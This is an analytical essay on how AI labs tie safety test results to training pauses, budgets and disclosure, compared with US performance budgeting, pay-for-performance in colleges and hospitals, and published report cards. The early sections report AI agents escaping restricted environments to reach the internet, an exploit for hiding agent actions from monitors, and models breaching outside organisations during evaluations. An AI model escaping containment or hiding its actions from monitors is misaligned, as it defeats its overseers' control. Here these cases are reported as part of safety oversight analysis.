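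Tests did affect how this pause ended. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. Some succeeded, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own configuration to move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses before resuming training, so it could probably have restarted sooner if the tests had found fewer of them. However, these tests examined the environment's security, and OpenAI could not have learned which settings to fix from a model's high score for general hacking ability.

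Outside testers found more weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another independent safety group, reported an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed and too late for readers to affect the restart.

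### Anthropic's engineers and its delayed training run

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, so those breaches are the most likely cause of the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

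The transfer of about 150 product engineers to security work started in April, well before that disclosure and in the same month that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Managers may have concluded from the model's hacking results that Anthropic's own systems needed better protection, but a fast-growing company with valuable secrets might have hired or moved security engineers anyway.

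Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the slowdowns were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". None of the pauses had followed a published rule for when to start, how long to last or what evidence would end the pause.

The pretraining delay is even less connected to any particular finding. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI quotes him as saying the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and reports that no specific security incident or concern prompted the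 delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that there was no credible concern that an incident had occurred.

Anthropic had findings that could have supported the decision. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of AI-driven searches across the industry. A few weeks earlier, METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. But Amodei didn't say that either finding prompted the decision. The political motive for announcing the release pause applies here too, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's actions as first steps towards following the laws Amodei wants.

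Test results could lengthen the delay, since Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was not satisfactory by January. This is an informed link, because he named no test or pass mark. A bad result might postpone training further, but even an excellent one would not have brought the start forward, because six weeks was the minimum.

The company also used the time to reassign staff. Mathur reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that over 100 more, including senior technical leaders, were to follow. These transfers slow model development as well as adding to safety work, so they show more willingness to sacrifice progress for safety than hiring extra safety staff would.

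Some of the new work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters to make it harder for hackers to steal its models and the techniques behind them. This helps keep dangerous models away from criminals, but it also protects trade secrets from competitors, which a company would want to do anyway. The number of staff on "safety and security" therefore overstates the resources Anthropic devotes solely to the public's benefit.

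### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes applying the idea to training and says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors and new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

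*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The team that wants to train a model writes a case explaining how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run.

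Test results inform the reviewers' votes but don't determine them, since no score dictates how a reviewer must vote. The separate vetoes make a bad result more likely to affect the decision, because a worried head of safety doesn't have to persuade the chief scientist. But all the reviewers work for the company, and the research lead has an obvious interest in seeing the run go ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi suggests also giving vetoes to the board and ordinary technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not concentrated at one level of management.

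Under the guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if staff don't respond to a priority alert within a set time. In August, OpenAI had described a looser arrangement in which the safety, security and research teams had 30 minutes to establish that the most serious kind of alert was a false alarm, and were otherwise "expected to pause the activity". The automatic pause doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to stop an expensive run, but a person can prevent it by acknowledging the alert, and what happens next is again a matter of judgement.

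A safety case for a training run needs different evidence from a release decision, because nobody can test the finished model before the run ends. The team has to rely on earlier models, tests of partly trained versions and attempts to break the containment. OpenAI's rule starts with reinforcement learning, after the company has paid for pretraining. Much of the money has therefore been spent before a reviewer can veto the run, which may make a veto harder to use.

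In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that they slowed its releases. The rule now has some effect inside the company, but outsiders can't judge how much. According to 卜, the guidelines say OpenAI should publicly disclose its findings when it investigates a serious case of misalignment, but a veto that prevented such a case would not necessarily become public.

The definition of an incident could also be too narrow. thezvi would count any attempt or intention by a model to break a rule as a misalignment incident, even if safeguards stop the model or it gives up for tactical reasons. Otherwise a team could treat a series of blocked escape attempts as proof that its containment works and overlook that they are also evidence of a failure in its alignment training.

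### The 14-day wait

Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones. According to Scripps News, the wait is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human involvement. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the laws Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

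The wait is a fixed rule that applies to models whatever their test results, so it isn't a formula link. It gives Anthropic time to study a model before relying on it. The link is informed if Anthropic then uses the tests to decide whether to let the model do research, but there is no link if it lets every model start work on day 15.

Two weeks allows only ten working days for testing, half of what the European Commission's code suggests for most kinds of evaluation, though Anthropic's own staff can start immediately.

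The 14-day wait delays research only a little when a new model is slightly better than the old one. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the company loses the equivalent of 1.4 days of work at the old pace by waiting. If it would make research 50% faster, the company loses seven days. The company therefore has the strongest reason to cut the wait short when a model is a large advance, which is also when it has the most to learn from testing. Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and can end it at any time.

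### Why resources respond differently from releases

A release decision usually has few options, so many test results leave it unchanged, whereas a budget can change by any amount. If each doubling of safety spending halves the expected loss from a model, the level of spending that minimizes the sum of spending and expected loss is proportional to the square root of the probability that the model is dangerous. In the earlier example, a flag raised that probability from 10% to 31%, which would justify about 75% more safety spending. A pass lowered it to 2.7%, which would justify cutting spending by about half. These percentages depend on the assumption about how well spending works, but under almost any similar assumption, a result too weak to stop a launch can still be a good reason to change a budget.

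Companies can't adjust that smoothly, because they reserve chips for large runs months ahead and a product engineer needs time to become a useful security engineer. But managers can order a pause in an afternoon, which may be one reason companies announced so many pauses in 2026.

A company can respond to a bad safety result by spending more on safety, spending less on the model, or spending more on the model to repair it, and the right choice is not always obvious. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release, it hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, according to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. The poor alignment results kept the model from customers but may have led OpenAI to give it more computing power. Anthropic made a similar repair to Mythos, according to thezvi's description of the company's risk report. It had to rewind the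 training because of a bad alignment mistake and repeat part of the work. An accountant could reasonably record that repeated work as either safety spending or ordinary development.

The share of computing power spent on safety would be a poor guide to how a company responds to test results, even if companies published it. Suppose a company uses 90 units of computing power to make a model more capable and 10 on safety. If a bad result leads it to cut the 90 units to 45, the safety share rises from 10% to 18% with no increase in safety work. If it instead doubles the 90 units to 180 and raises safety to 15, the safety share falls below 8% even though safety work has grown by half. Outsiders would need to know both amounts and the reasons for any change.

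Managers can reassign chips and staff without announcing it, so they have less reason to think about readers. Publication may have more effect through recruitment. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a published safety record can lead researchers to change companies and change what rivals spend money on. However, he gives no figures, and his claim is about a company's practices, which candidates may judge quite differently from its test scores.

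## What happened when governments tied budgets to performance scores

AI companies seldom publish their internal budgets, so outsiders can't measure how much a test result affects spending. Governments publish their budgets, and some also score their own programmes. The United States began scoring its programmes on a large scale in 2002, and several researchers have since compared the scores with the funding that followed.

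### How PART worked

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's annual budget, introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) under George W. Bush. PART's stated purpose was "making budget decisions based on results". For each federal programme, an OMB examiner consulted the officials who ran it and then answered roughly 30 questions, most of them yes-or-no. Purpose and design counted for 20% of the score, planning for 10%, management for 20% and results for 50%.

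Wang and Biedermann (2012), in *PART*, give the example of Foster Care, which pays states to look after abused or neglected children. The programme scored 80 for purpose, 88 for planning, 100 for management and 66 for results. These scores were weighted at 20%, 10%, 20% and 50%, for a total of 77.8 and a grade of "moderately effective". Programmes needed 85 for "effective" and 50 for "adequate", and anything below 50 was "ineffective".

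OMB gave a fifth grade, "results not demonstrated", to any programme without adequate measures or data, whatever its score. *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB* (Gilmour and Lewis, 2005) reports that 51% of the 234 programmes assessed in the first year received this grade. In the second year, 41% of the 176 newly assessed programmes received it. Half of each score was supposed to depend on results, but OMB often had no good way to measure them.

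The administration said that performance would be one consideration in setting budgets, that politics would be another, and that a low budget could itself cause poor performance. It never promised a formula for turning scores into budgets, so PART was an informed link in the terms used for AI decisions.

### How the scores affected the president's proposals

Individual cases suggest almost no connection between scores and budgets. Two programmes scored 15 out of 100 in the budget for fiscal year 2005. The president proposed abolishing the one that helped states pay for imprisoning foreign offenders and giving 16% more to the one that compensated disabled veterans. A national programme of school tests scored 94 and got no increase.

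Gilmour and Lewis found a clearer pattern when they compared several hundred programmes. Ten extra points on a programme's score was associated with a proposed increase of 4 to 5% of its budget, after allowing for the programme's age, its type and several signs of political support. The scores and these other factors together explained between 13% and 27% of the variation in proposed budget changes, so most of the variation had other causes.

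This correlation could appear even if OMB ignored the scores, because an administration that likes a programme might give it both a high score and more money. Gilmour and Lewis therefore used the second year's data to test whether budgets rose when scores rose. Since a programme's political character stays much the same from one year to the next, they reasoned that such a pattern would probably mean the score itself had some effect. They found that a ten-point improvement went with a budget increase of, again, 4 to 5%.

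This method is sensible, but it doesn't remove politics completely. OMB did not reassess every programme, and it did most reassessments at the programme's request. Officials with friends in the administration may have found it easier to request one and to get a better result. Gilmour and Lewis acknowledge that their method fails if politics also influences which scores change. The estimate was also imprecise. In one of their two models, it was statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

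The effect varied with the size of the programme. This table shows the budget increase associated with ten extra points, calculated from Gilmour and Lewis's coefficients.

| Annual budget | First group of programmes | Second group of programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| $75 million to $500 million | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| Over $500 million | 0.6% | 2.3% |

Gilmour and Lewis estimate the effect for small programmes at between 1.3% and 13.5%. The lower figure seems to include only the extra effect of being small, not the effect shared by programmes of every size. In the second group, the differences in effect between programme sizes could easily be due to chance.

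The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found a similar pattern in the first year's budget when it analysed 196 programmes whose funding Congress sets each year (*Observations on the Use of OMB's Program Assessment Rating Tool*, 2004). Ten extra PART points were associated with an increase of about 11% in proposed funding for the smallest third of programmes, but had no reliable effect on the rest. The largest programmes seemed to show a weak effect, but it disappeared when GAO left out a single policing programme that faced a 77% cut. PART scores never explained more than about 15% of the variation in proposed funding.

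Gilmour and Lewis think large programmes are harder to cut because they have long histories and many supporters. OMB could propose ending a small programme with a bad score without facing much opposition. If they are right, scores had the most influence on the budgets of the smallest programmes.

### Purpose counted for more than results

PART was meant to reward programmes that achieved results. Results counted two and a half times as much as purpose in the overall score, so if OMB had simply followed that score, ten extra points for results should have affected a programme's budget about two and a half times as much as ten extra points for purpose.

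In Gilmour and Lewis's first group, ten more points for results were associated with a 2.4% budget increase, about what the weights implied. Ten more points for purpose were associated with a 3.3% increase, more than three times what the weights implied. In the second group, the increase associated with purpose was 5.8%, and results had no detectable effect.

Gilmour and Lewis suspected that OMB fell back on what it could measure. Purpose scores partly reflected good paperwork, since an agency with clear mission statements and plans could score well without evidence that its programme worked. If this explanation is right, purpose scores should matter most for programmes without adequate measures of results. The second group fit this pattern and the first showed the opposite, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

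Political preferences may also have influenced answers to the purpose questions, which included whether a programme addressed an existing need and whether it duplicated other public or private efforts. A Republican and a Democrat could read the same evidence and answer both questions differently. Some of the purpose score's effect may therefore reflect the administration's own preferences.

Programmes received lower results scores when they gave no evidence for their answers. *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?* (Heinrich, 2011) examined the assessments of 95 programmes run by the Department of Health and Human Services. The average results score was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a programme lost about 0.18 for each of the five results questions it answered with no evidence. Yet fewer than one programme in ten offered evidence from outsiders on whether it was meeting its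 long-term goals, and about half offered no evidence on how they compared with similar programmes.

Grades improved over time. By 2009 OMB reported that only 17% of programmes were graded "results not demonstrated", while 49% were graded effective or moderately effective. Government may have improved, or at least become better at measuring its performance. Heinrich also relays two other explanations, that agencies had learned how to answer the questions and that OMB had relaxed its standards. The grades alone can't show which explanation is right.

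### What Congress did with the scores

The president only proposes a budget, and Congress decides what to spend. Wang and Biedermann compared 977 assessments from 2004 to 2008 with the money Congress provided. Programmes with higher scores did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wang and Biedermann concluded that there was not enough evidence of any effect.

One of their models gives an effect of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.02, which would normally be strong evidence of a real effect, but they report a p-value of 0.74, which is no evidence of one. At least one of these numbers must be wrong. Their data also include a programme whose funding rose by 1,110%, and a few such extremes can easily hide a modest effect. Gilmour and Lewis left out changes above 100%.

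Heinrich also found no connection between scores and later funding. But she measured changes in millions of dollars, so her results were dominated by the biggest programmes, where both GAO and Gilmour and Lewis had found the weakest effects. Neither study rules out a small influence on Congress. Blanchard, whose study Heinrich summarises, found that programmes with better results scores received more money, most clearly in fiscal year 2006, and concluded that Congress was learning to use the scores. Stalebrink and Frisco, whom Heinrich also cites, read nearly 7,000 reports of congressional hearings and concluded that members rarely applied the scores to spending decisions.

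Interview evidence is consistent with the hearings. For *PART Focuses Attention on Program Performance* (2005), GAO interviewed staff of the committees that oversaw four agencies and found that most did not use PART. Many had seen the grades but not the reasoning behind them. OMB had given an "ineffective" rating to a programme that helped pay for the education of health workers who agreed to work in underserved areas. Committee staff said OMB could have made a better case by showing that the workers did not end up in those areas. Instead, the grade was based partly on a lack of the necessary evaluations, and the summary sheet did not make this clear.

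Staff also complained that OMB had chosen the programmes, the measures and the boundaries between programmes without involving them. OMB sometimes gave a single grade to several loosely related projects, which did not help a committee choose between them. Most staff said they would be more likely to use the results if OMB consulted them earlier.

A few committee reports cited scores. In one, the House Appropriations Committee praised the State Department's exchange programmes for scoring 98 and 97. In another, it encouraged the Department of Energy to plan its oil and gas research better after a poor score. It is hard to know whether these scores changed anyone's mind, since legislators can quote a number to support a decision they have already made.

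PART may have had more effect on how agencies ran their programmes than on their budgets. Of the 612 recommendations from the first year's assessments, 82% concerned a programme's design, management or measurement, and 18% its funding. For example, OMB used the Foster Care assessment to argue that the programme was rewarding states for keeping children in care, and proposed letting states choose a different payment arrangement. A study of budget changes would miss a reform like that. However, by February 2005 agencies had not fully carried out most of the recommendations, and GAO thought it too soon to say whether they worked. The Obama administration later replaced PART with its own system.

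### Why governments avoid automatic links

Most other rich countries also use results loosely. In a 2023 OECD survey, 28 of the 33 countries that replied practised some form of performance budgeting, and 20 of those used results to inform annual allocations. Nine had measures for ministries that missed their targets, such as closer scrutiny or consequences for later budgets. But the OECD reports that no country made spending rise and fall directly with results. These are governments' own descriptions, and an official can truthfully say that results informed a budget even if it would have been the same without them.

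Poor results are often a reason to spend more. OMB judged that the tax authority's efforts to prevent errors and fraud in a tax credit for low earners were ineffective, then proposed extra money to improve them. It did the same for the clean-up of contaminated nuclear sites. Conversely, a programme to secure nuclear materials abroad was graded effective but faced a cut, because slow international negotiations had left it with unspent money.

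The underlying problem is that a score measures what a programme did with last year's money, while a budget should depend on what it would do with more. Suppose one clinic cures 80% of its patients and has room for everyone who needs it, while another cures 40% and has a long waiting list. With an extra $1 million, the first might find only 50 more patients and cure 40, while the second might treat 500 more and cure 200. A formula that rewarded the higher cure rate would give the money to the first clinic, even though the second would cure 160 more people with it.

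Cutting a failing programme can also hurt the people who depend on it, especially if nobody else provides the service. And no score can determine how much a country should care about veterans compared with oil research. Even agreeing on what to measure is difficult. France had 1,300 performance indicators in its budget in 2006 and still had 882 in 2024, after years of trying to simplify them.

### Paying colleges by results

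Governments do use formulas to tie funding to results for narrower purposes, where one agency pays many similar organisations and can count what they produce. In 1979 Tennessee became the first American state to pay public colleges partly by results, with a small bonus on top of their ordinary funding. Many other states followed. Under a 2010 law, Tennessee now distributes most of its general funding for colleges according to outcomes such as degrees awarded and students who reach a set number of credits, with extra weight for students from poorer families.

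The measured effects have been disappointing. *Evaluating the Impacts of "New" Performance Funding in Higher Education* (Hillman, Tandberg and Fryar, 2015) examines community colleges in Washington State, which earned money when students passed certain milestones. These colleges did not generally keep more students or award more two-year degrees than colleges elsewhere. They did award more short certificates, which take less time to complete and are usually worth less to the student.

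In *The Effect of Large-Scale Performance-Based Funding in Higher Education*, Ward and Ost (2021) studied Ohio and Tennessee, where nearly all state funding depends on performance. They found no evidence that the formulas improved the main academic outcomes. Supporters could argue that most states put too little money at stake to change anything, but that doesn't explain the result in these two states. The sample is small, though an effect should have been easiest to see there.

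A college can raise its graduation rate by teaching better or by admitting students who were likely to graduate anyway. Umbricht, Fernandez and Ortagus (2017), in *An Examination of the (Un)Intended Consequences of Performance Funding in Higher Education*, found that Indiana's public universities became more selective after the state introduced its performance funding formula, but did not produce more graduates. Ortagus, Kelchen and colleagues (2020) reviewed the wider research in *Performance-Based Funding in American Higher Education* and found that such policies had no effect or a modest positive one on retention and graduation, with compelling evidence that they reduced access for disadvantaged students. Extra payments for poorer students are meant to prevent this, but the state has to guess how large a payment would outweigh the risk that the student drops out.

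### Paying hospitals by score

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans, tried the same approach with hospitals in an experiment that began in 2003. It paid bonuses of 1% or 2% to those that did best on measures such as giving heart attack patients the recommended drugs.

*Public Reporting and Pay for Performance in Hospital Quality Improvement* (Lindenauer, Remus and colleagues, 2007) compared 207 hospitals in the experiment, which could earn bonuses, with 406 that published the same kinds of scores but could not. Over two years, the first group improved by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more than the second. Because both groups published their scores, the comparison separates the effect of money from the effect of publication, which the evidence on AI almost never allows. However, the hospitals in the experiment had volunteered and may have been keener to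 improve than the others.

Better scores did not lead to fewer deaths. In *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes*, Jha, Joynt and colleagues (2012) followed the experiment for six years and found no difference in 30-day death rates between participating hospitals and others. The participating hospitals had provided more of the treatments Medicare rewarded, but those treatments apparently had too little effect on survival. Medicare still extended score-based payment to most general hospitals in 2012. In *Association Between the Value-Based Purchasing Pay for Performance Program and Patient Mortality in US Hospitals*, Figueroa, Tsugawa and colleagues (2016) found no fall in deaths from that programme.

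Medicare's penalties for readmissions looked more successful. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments, now by up to 3%, to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman et al., 2016) found that readmission rates for the conditions first covered by the penalties fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015, while rates for other conditions fell from 15.3% to 13.1%. Either the penalties led hospitals to take more care with all their patients, or much of the fall would have happened without them.

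Part of the improvement may not have been real. Medicare adjusts readmission rates for how ill the patients are, and around the time the penalties began, it changed its billing system so that hospitals could list more diagnoses per patient. Even without any cheating, this made patients look sicker on paper, so the same number of readmissions looked like better care. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) estimated that the billing change accounted for about half of the apparent reduction, in *Decreases in Readmissions Credited to Medicare's Program to Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*.

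Researchers also disagree about whether the penalties increased deaths, since a hospital can avoid a readmission by turning away someone who needs to come back. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) found that deaths after discharge rose among patients with heart failure and pneumonia once the government had announced the programme. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) found that these deaths were already rising before the announcement and did not rise faster after it. The two groups studied largely the same patients and disagree mostly about what would have happened without the penalties, which is still unresolved after years of data on millions of hospital stays.

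Schemes of this kind may nonetheless do some good on average. *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (Gerrish, 2016) combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies and found a small positive average effect. The effect was two to three times as large where organisations also followed recommended management practices, although well-run organisations are probably more likely to adopt those practices. Performance management includes setting targets and tracking results as well as paying for them, so the average is weak evidence about the effect of formula payments.

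### What carries over to AI budgets

The split between OMB and Congress closely resembles one inside AI companies. At OpenAI, an advisory group assesses a model and the company's leaders decide what to do. Congressional staff ignored PART largely because they had no say in what it measured and couldn't see the evidence for its grades. A chief executive could ignore a safety team's score for the same reasons. Agreeing on the tests and thresholds with the people who control the money, before anyone knows the results, would at least remove the objection that they had no say in what was measured.

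AI companies are also likely to favor paperwork over results, as OMB did. Checking that a developer has a risk officer, a written policy and a long system card is much easier than checking that its models are safe. SaferAI's ratings of company frameworks cover only written policies, so a government that awarded money according to them would mostly be paying for better documents.

The grade "results not demonstrated" resembles a developer's statement that it cannot rule out a danger, because in both cases someone has to decide what to do about missing evidence. The Bush administration warned that a programme that failed year after year to measure its performance would eventually fail the test as surely as one shown not to work. This is a reasonable rule for AI developers too, because otherwise a company could protect its budget by not looking hard for dangers. But the rule works only if better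 tests are possible, and for some dangers nobody yet knows how to build them.

An AI budget should also specify whose money a bad result affects. Cutting a whole project's budget after a failed safety test would take money from the people repairing the model. It would also give staff a reason not to report what they found, and that incentive grows as more money depends on the score.

The size of PART's effects doesn't show how much funding at Anthropic or Google would change with a ten-point difference on a safety test. OMB scored hundreds of programmes with one questionnaire, which let researchers average out the peculiarities of each, but an AI developer releases only a few major models a year and changes its tests between them. OMB's scores also fed into an annual budget, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. A yearly formula would often reward or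 punish a company for a model it no longer sells.

Colleges and hospitals also depend on an outside payer that can impose a formula on them. An AI company that ties its own spending to test results can reverse that decision, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A developer would find a formula harder to abandon if a government or a large customer imposed it.

The hardest difference to overcome between Medicare and AI testing is that Medicare can count deaths. Researchers compared hospital scores with patient outcomes and found that better scores weren't saving lives. AI developers can compare test results with minor incidents, such as successful jailbreaks or agents that exceed their instructions, but they have no outcomes to compare for the catastrophes that worry people most. A company could therefore spend years paying for better scores without learning whether the money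 made its systems safer.

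## What publishing scores did to hospitals, restaurants and polluters

Nobody pays AI developers according to the results in their system cards, so publishing a card can only have an effect if people read it or the developer expects them to. Researchers have studied how publishing results affects hospitals, restaurants and factories. The most useful studies compare organisations whose results became public with similar ones whose results stayed private.

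### Two routes from a published score to better performance

*Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) describes two routes by which measuring health care might improve it. Patients, or the employers who pay for their care, can use the results to choose better hospitals (selection), or hospitals can change how they deliver care.

Suppose two hospitals treat 100 patients each, and 2% of patients die at one and 4% at the other. If 25 patients move from the worse hospital to the better one, the overall death rate falls from 3% to 2.75%, although neither hospital has improved. If the worse hospital instead cuts its own death rate to 3%, the overall rate falls to 2.5%.

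A hospital can improve after seeing its results in private, but publishing them may give it a stronger reason to. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) suggests that hospitals may want to protect their reputation even if no patients leave. A poor reputation can make it harder to recruit doctors and nurses or to raise money.

Berwick and colleagues concluded that neither route worked reliably in American health care. The people who could choose between hospitals often lacked the skill, knowledge or motivation to use the data, and many hospitals lacked the capacity to change.

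### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

In 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers in Madison, published a safety report on 24 Wisconsin hospitals. The report rated each hospital better than expected, as expected or worse than expected for deaths and complications in several kinds of care, and listed the best hospitals first. The Madison newspaper carried the report as an insert, and employers sent it to their workers' homes.

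In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) compared hospitals in a public report with the state's other 98 general hospitals, which they randomly assigned to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. Missing data later reduced the total across the three groups to 115 hospitals. The hospitals with private reports knew as much about their own obstetric results as those in the public report, so comparing these two groups gives an estimate of the effect of publication itself.

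| Outcome | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in obstetrics that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Low scorers in obstetrics that still scored low two years later | 1 of 8 | Two-thirds of 15 | Almost two-thirds of 12 |

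The first three rows come from a survey nine months after publication, and the last comes from the 2005 follow-up. Private information seems to have helped a little, and publication much more.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Hibbard and colleagues could not randomly assign hospitals to the public report, and the Alliance may already have made the hospitals in it more attentive to quality. The hospitals also reported their own improvement efforts, and those in the public report had the most reason to exaggerate.

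In the follow-up, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount after Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and for how precisely they could measure each hospital's performance. The difference returned only when they left out one large hospital in the public report whose rating had fallen. A hospital that got worse after publication belongs in the result, so the two-year advantage of publication is uncertain.

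Any effect of publishing the scores probably came through reputation. Hibbard and colleagues found no shift in patients towards the better hospitals in the year after publication. Two years later, only 10% of people who had come across the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital, but almost half had talked to others about it. Before publication, 40% of people surveyed could name a low-rated hospital. Shortly afterwards, 63% of those who had come across the report could, but this fell to 46% after two years.

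More than 85% of doctors in the area worked with only one hospital, so changing hospitals usually meant changing doctors. Patients elsewhere might have changed hospitals more readily.

The hospitals in the public report also trusted it less than the others did. Those with the worst obstetric scores trusted it least but reported doing the most work on the problems it identified. An AI developer that publicly disputes an outsider's finding may likewise be fixing the fault.

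### New York's heart surgeons

In 1990, New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It later added figures for individual surgeons. Hannan and colleagues (1994) found that the adjusted death rate fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

Publication may explain only part of New York's decline. Ghali and colleagues (1997) found a similar decline in Massachusetts, which did not publish such reports. New York's adjusted rate would also have fallen if hospitals had simply begun recording their patients' illnesses more fully, as happened with Medicare's readmission figures.

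A surgeon can also lower their death rate by refusing to operate on people who are likely to die. Adjusting the rate for patients' illness is meant to remove this incentive, but a surgeon may notice signs of frailty that the state's data don't include. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which both published surgical results, with those in other states. The study counted patients whether or not they had surgery, so hospitals could not improve the figures by turning people away.

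"Is More Information Better?", a 2003 study of public report cards on cardiac surgery in New York and Pennsylvania, found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients and outcomes became worse, especially for the sickest. It concluded that the report cards had reduced patients' welfare, at least in the short run.

Peterson and colleagues (1998) had reached a more favourable conclusion. Among elderly bypass patients, deaths fell faster in New York than in the country as a whole, and heart attack patients in New York did not become less likely to have the operation. Both studies could be right about who got surgery, because hospitals can do more operations overall but fewer on the sickest patients. Their findings conflict more seriously on whether patients benefited. A study of surgery patients can't settle that, because it leaves out anyone a surgeon turned away.

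Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, assessed the wider research in *Can the public release of performance data in health care influence the behaviour of consumers*. It concluded that publishing performance data may make little or no difference to the choices of patients and providers, or to how well providers perform. It found no evidence about harmful effects or how purchasers of care respond, and judged the evidence inadequate to guide policy directly.

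Cochrane's average need not contradict the Wisconsin result. Hibbard and colleagues point out that most public reports are complex and hard to interpret, whereas the Alliance's was easy to read and widely distributed. The average is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of an ordinary report, but a poor one for an unusually clear report.

### Los Angeles restaurants

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving restaurants a card after each hygiene inspection. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while a restaurant below 70 got a card showing its score. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others made display voluntary for some months.

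In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that after the grade cards were introduced, inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points where display was compulsory and 3.3 where it was voluntary, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Unlike the patients in Wisconsin, diners apparently used the grades to choose where to eat.

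Jin and Leslie used hospital records to show that kitchens had become cleaner. Higher scores alone don't prove this, since inspectors may have become more lenient once a low grade could drive away a restaurant's customers. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

This became one of the best-known findings about public disclosure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. Officials or commentators had cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates the researchers identified. The researchers had believed the finding themselves until they tried to design a similar study in Seattle.

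Ho and colleagues found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit Southern California shortly before the period that Jin and Leslie studied. Investigators traced it mainly to a single large egg ranch. Illness was falling across the region before Los Angeles began grading restaurants in January 1998. In Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, reported salmonella cases fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

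They then ran Jin and Leslie's calculation on the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, and found much the same benefit. This placebo test should have found no benefit, because none of those counties had changed its policy.

The calculation also contained a statistical error. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, since restaurant grades shouldn't affect them. But their model assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In the rest of Southern California, admissions had fallen by about 17% for food-borne illness and risen by about 9% for other digestive illnesses. Admissions in Los Angeles had changed by almost exactly the same amounts.

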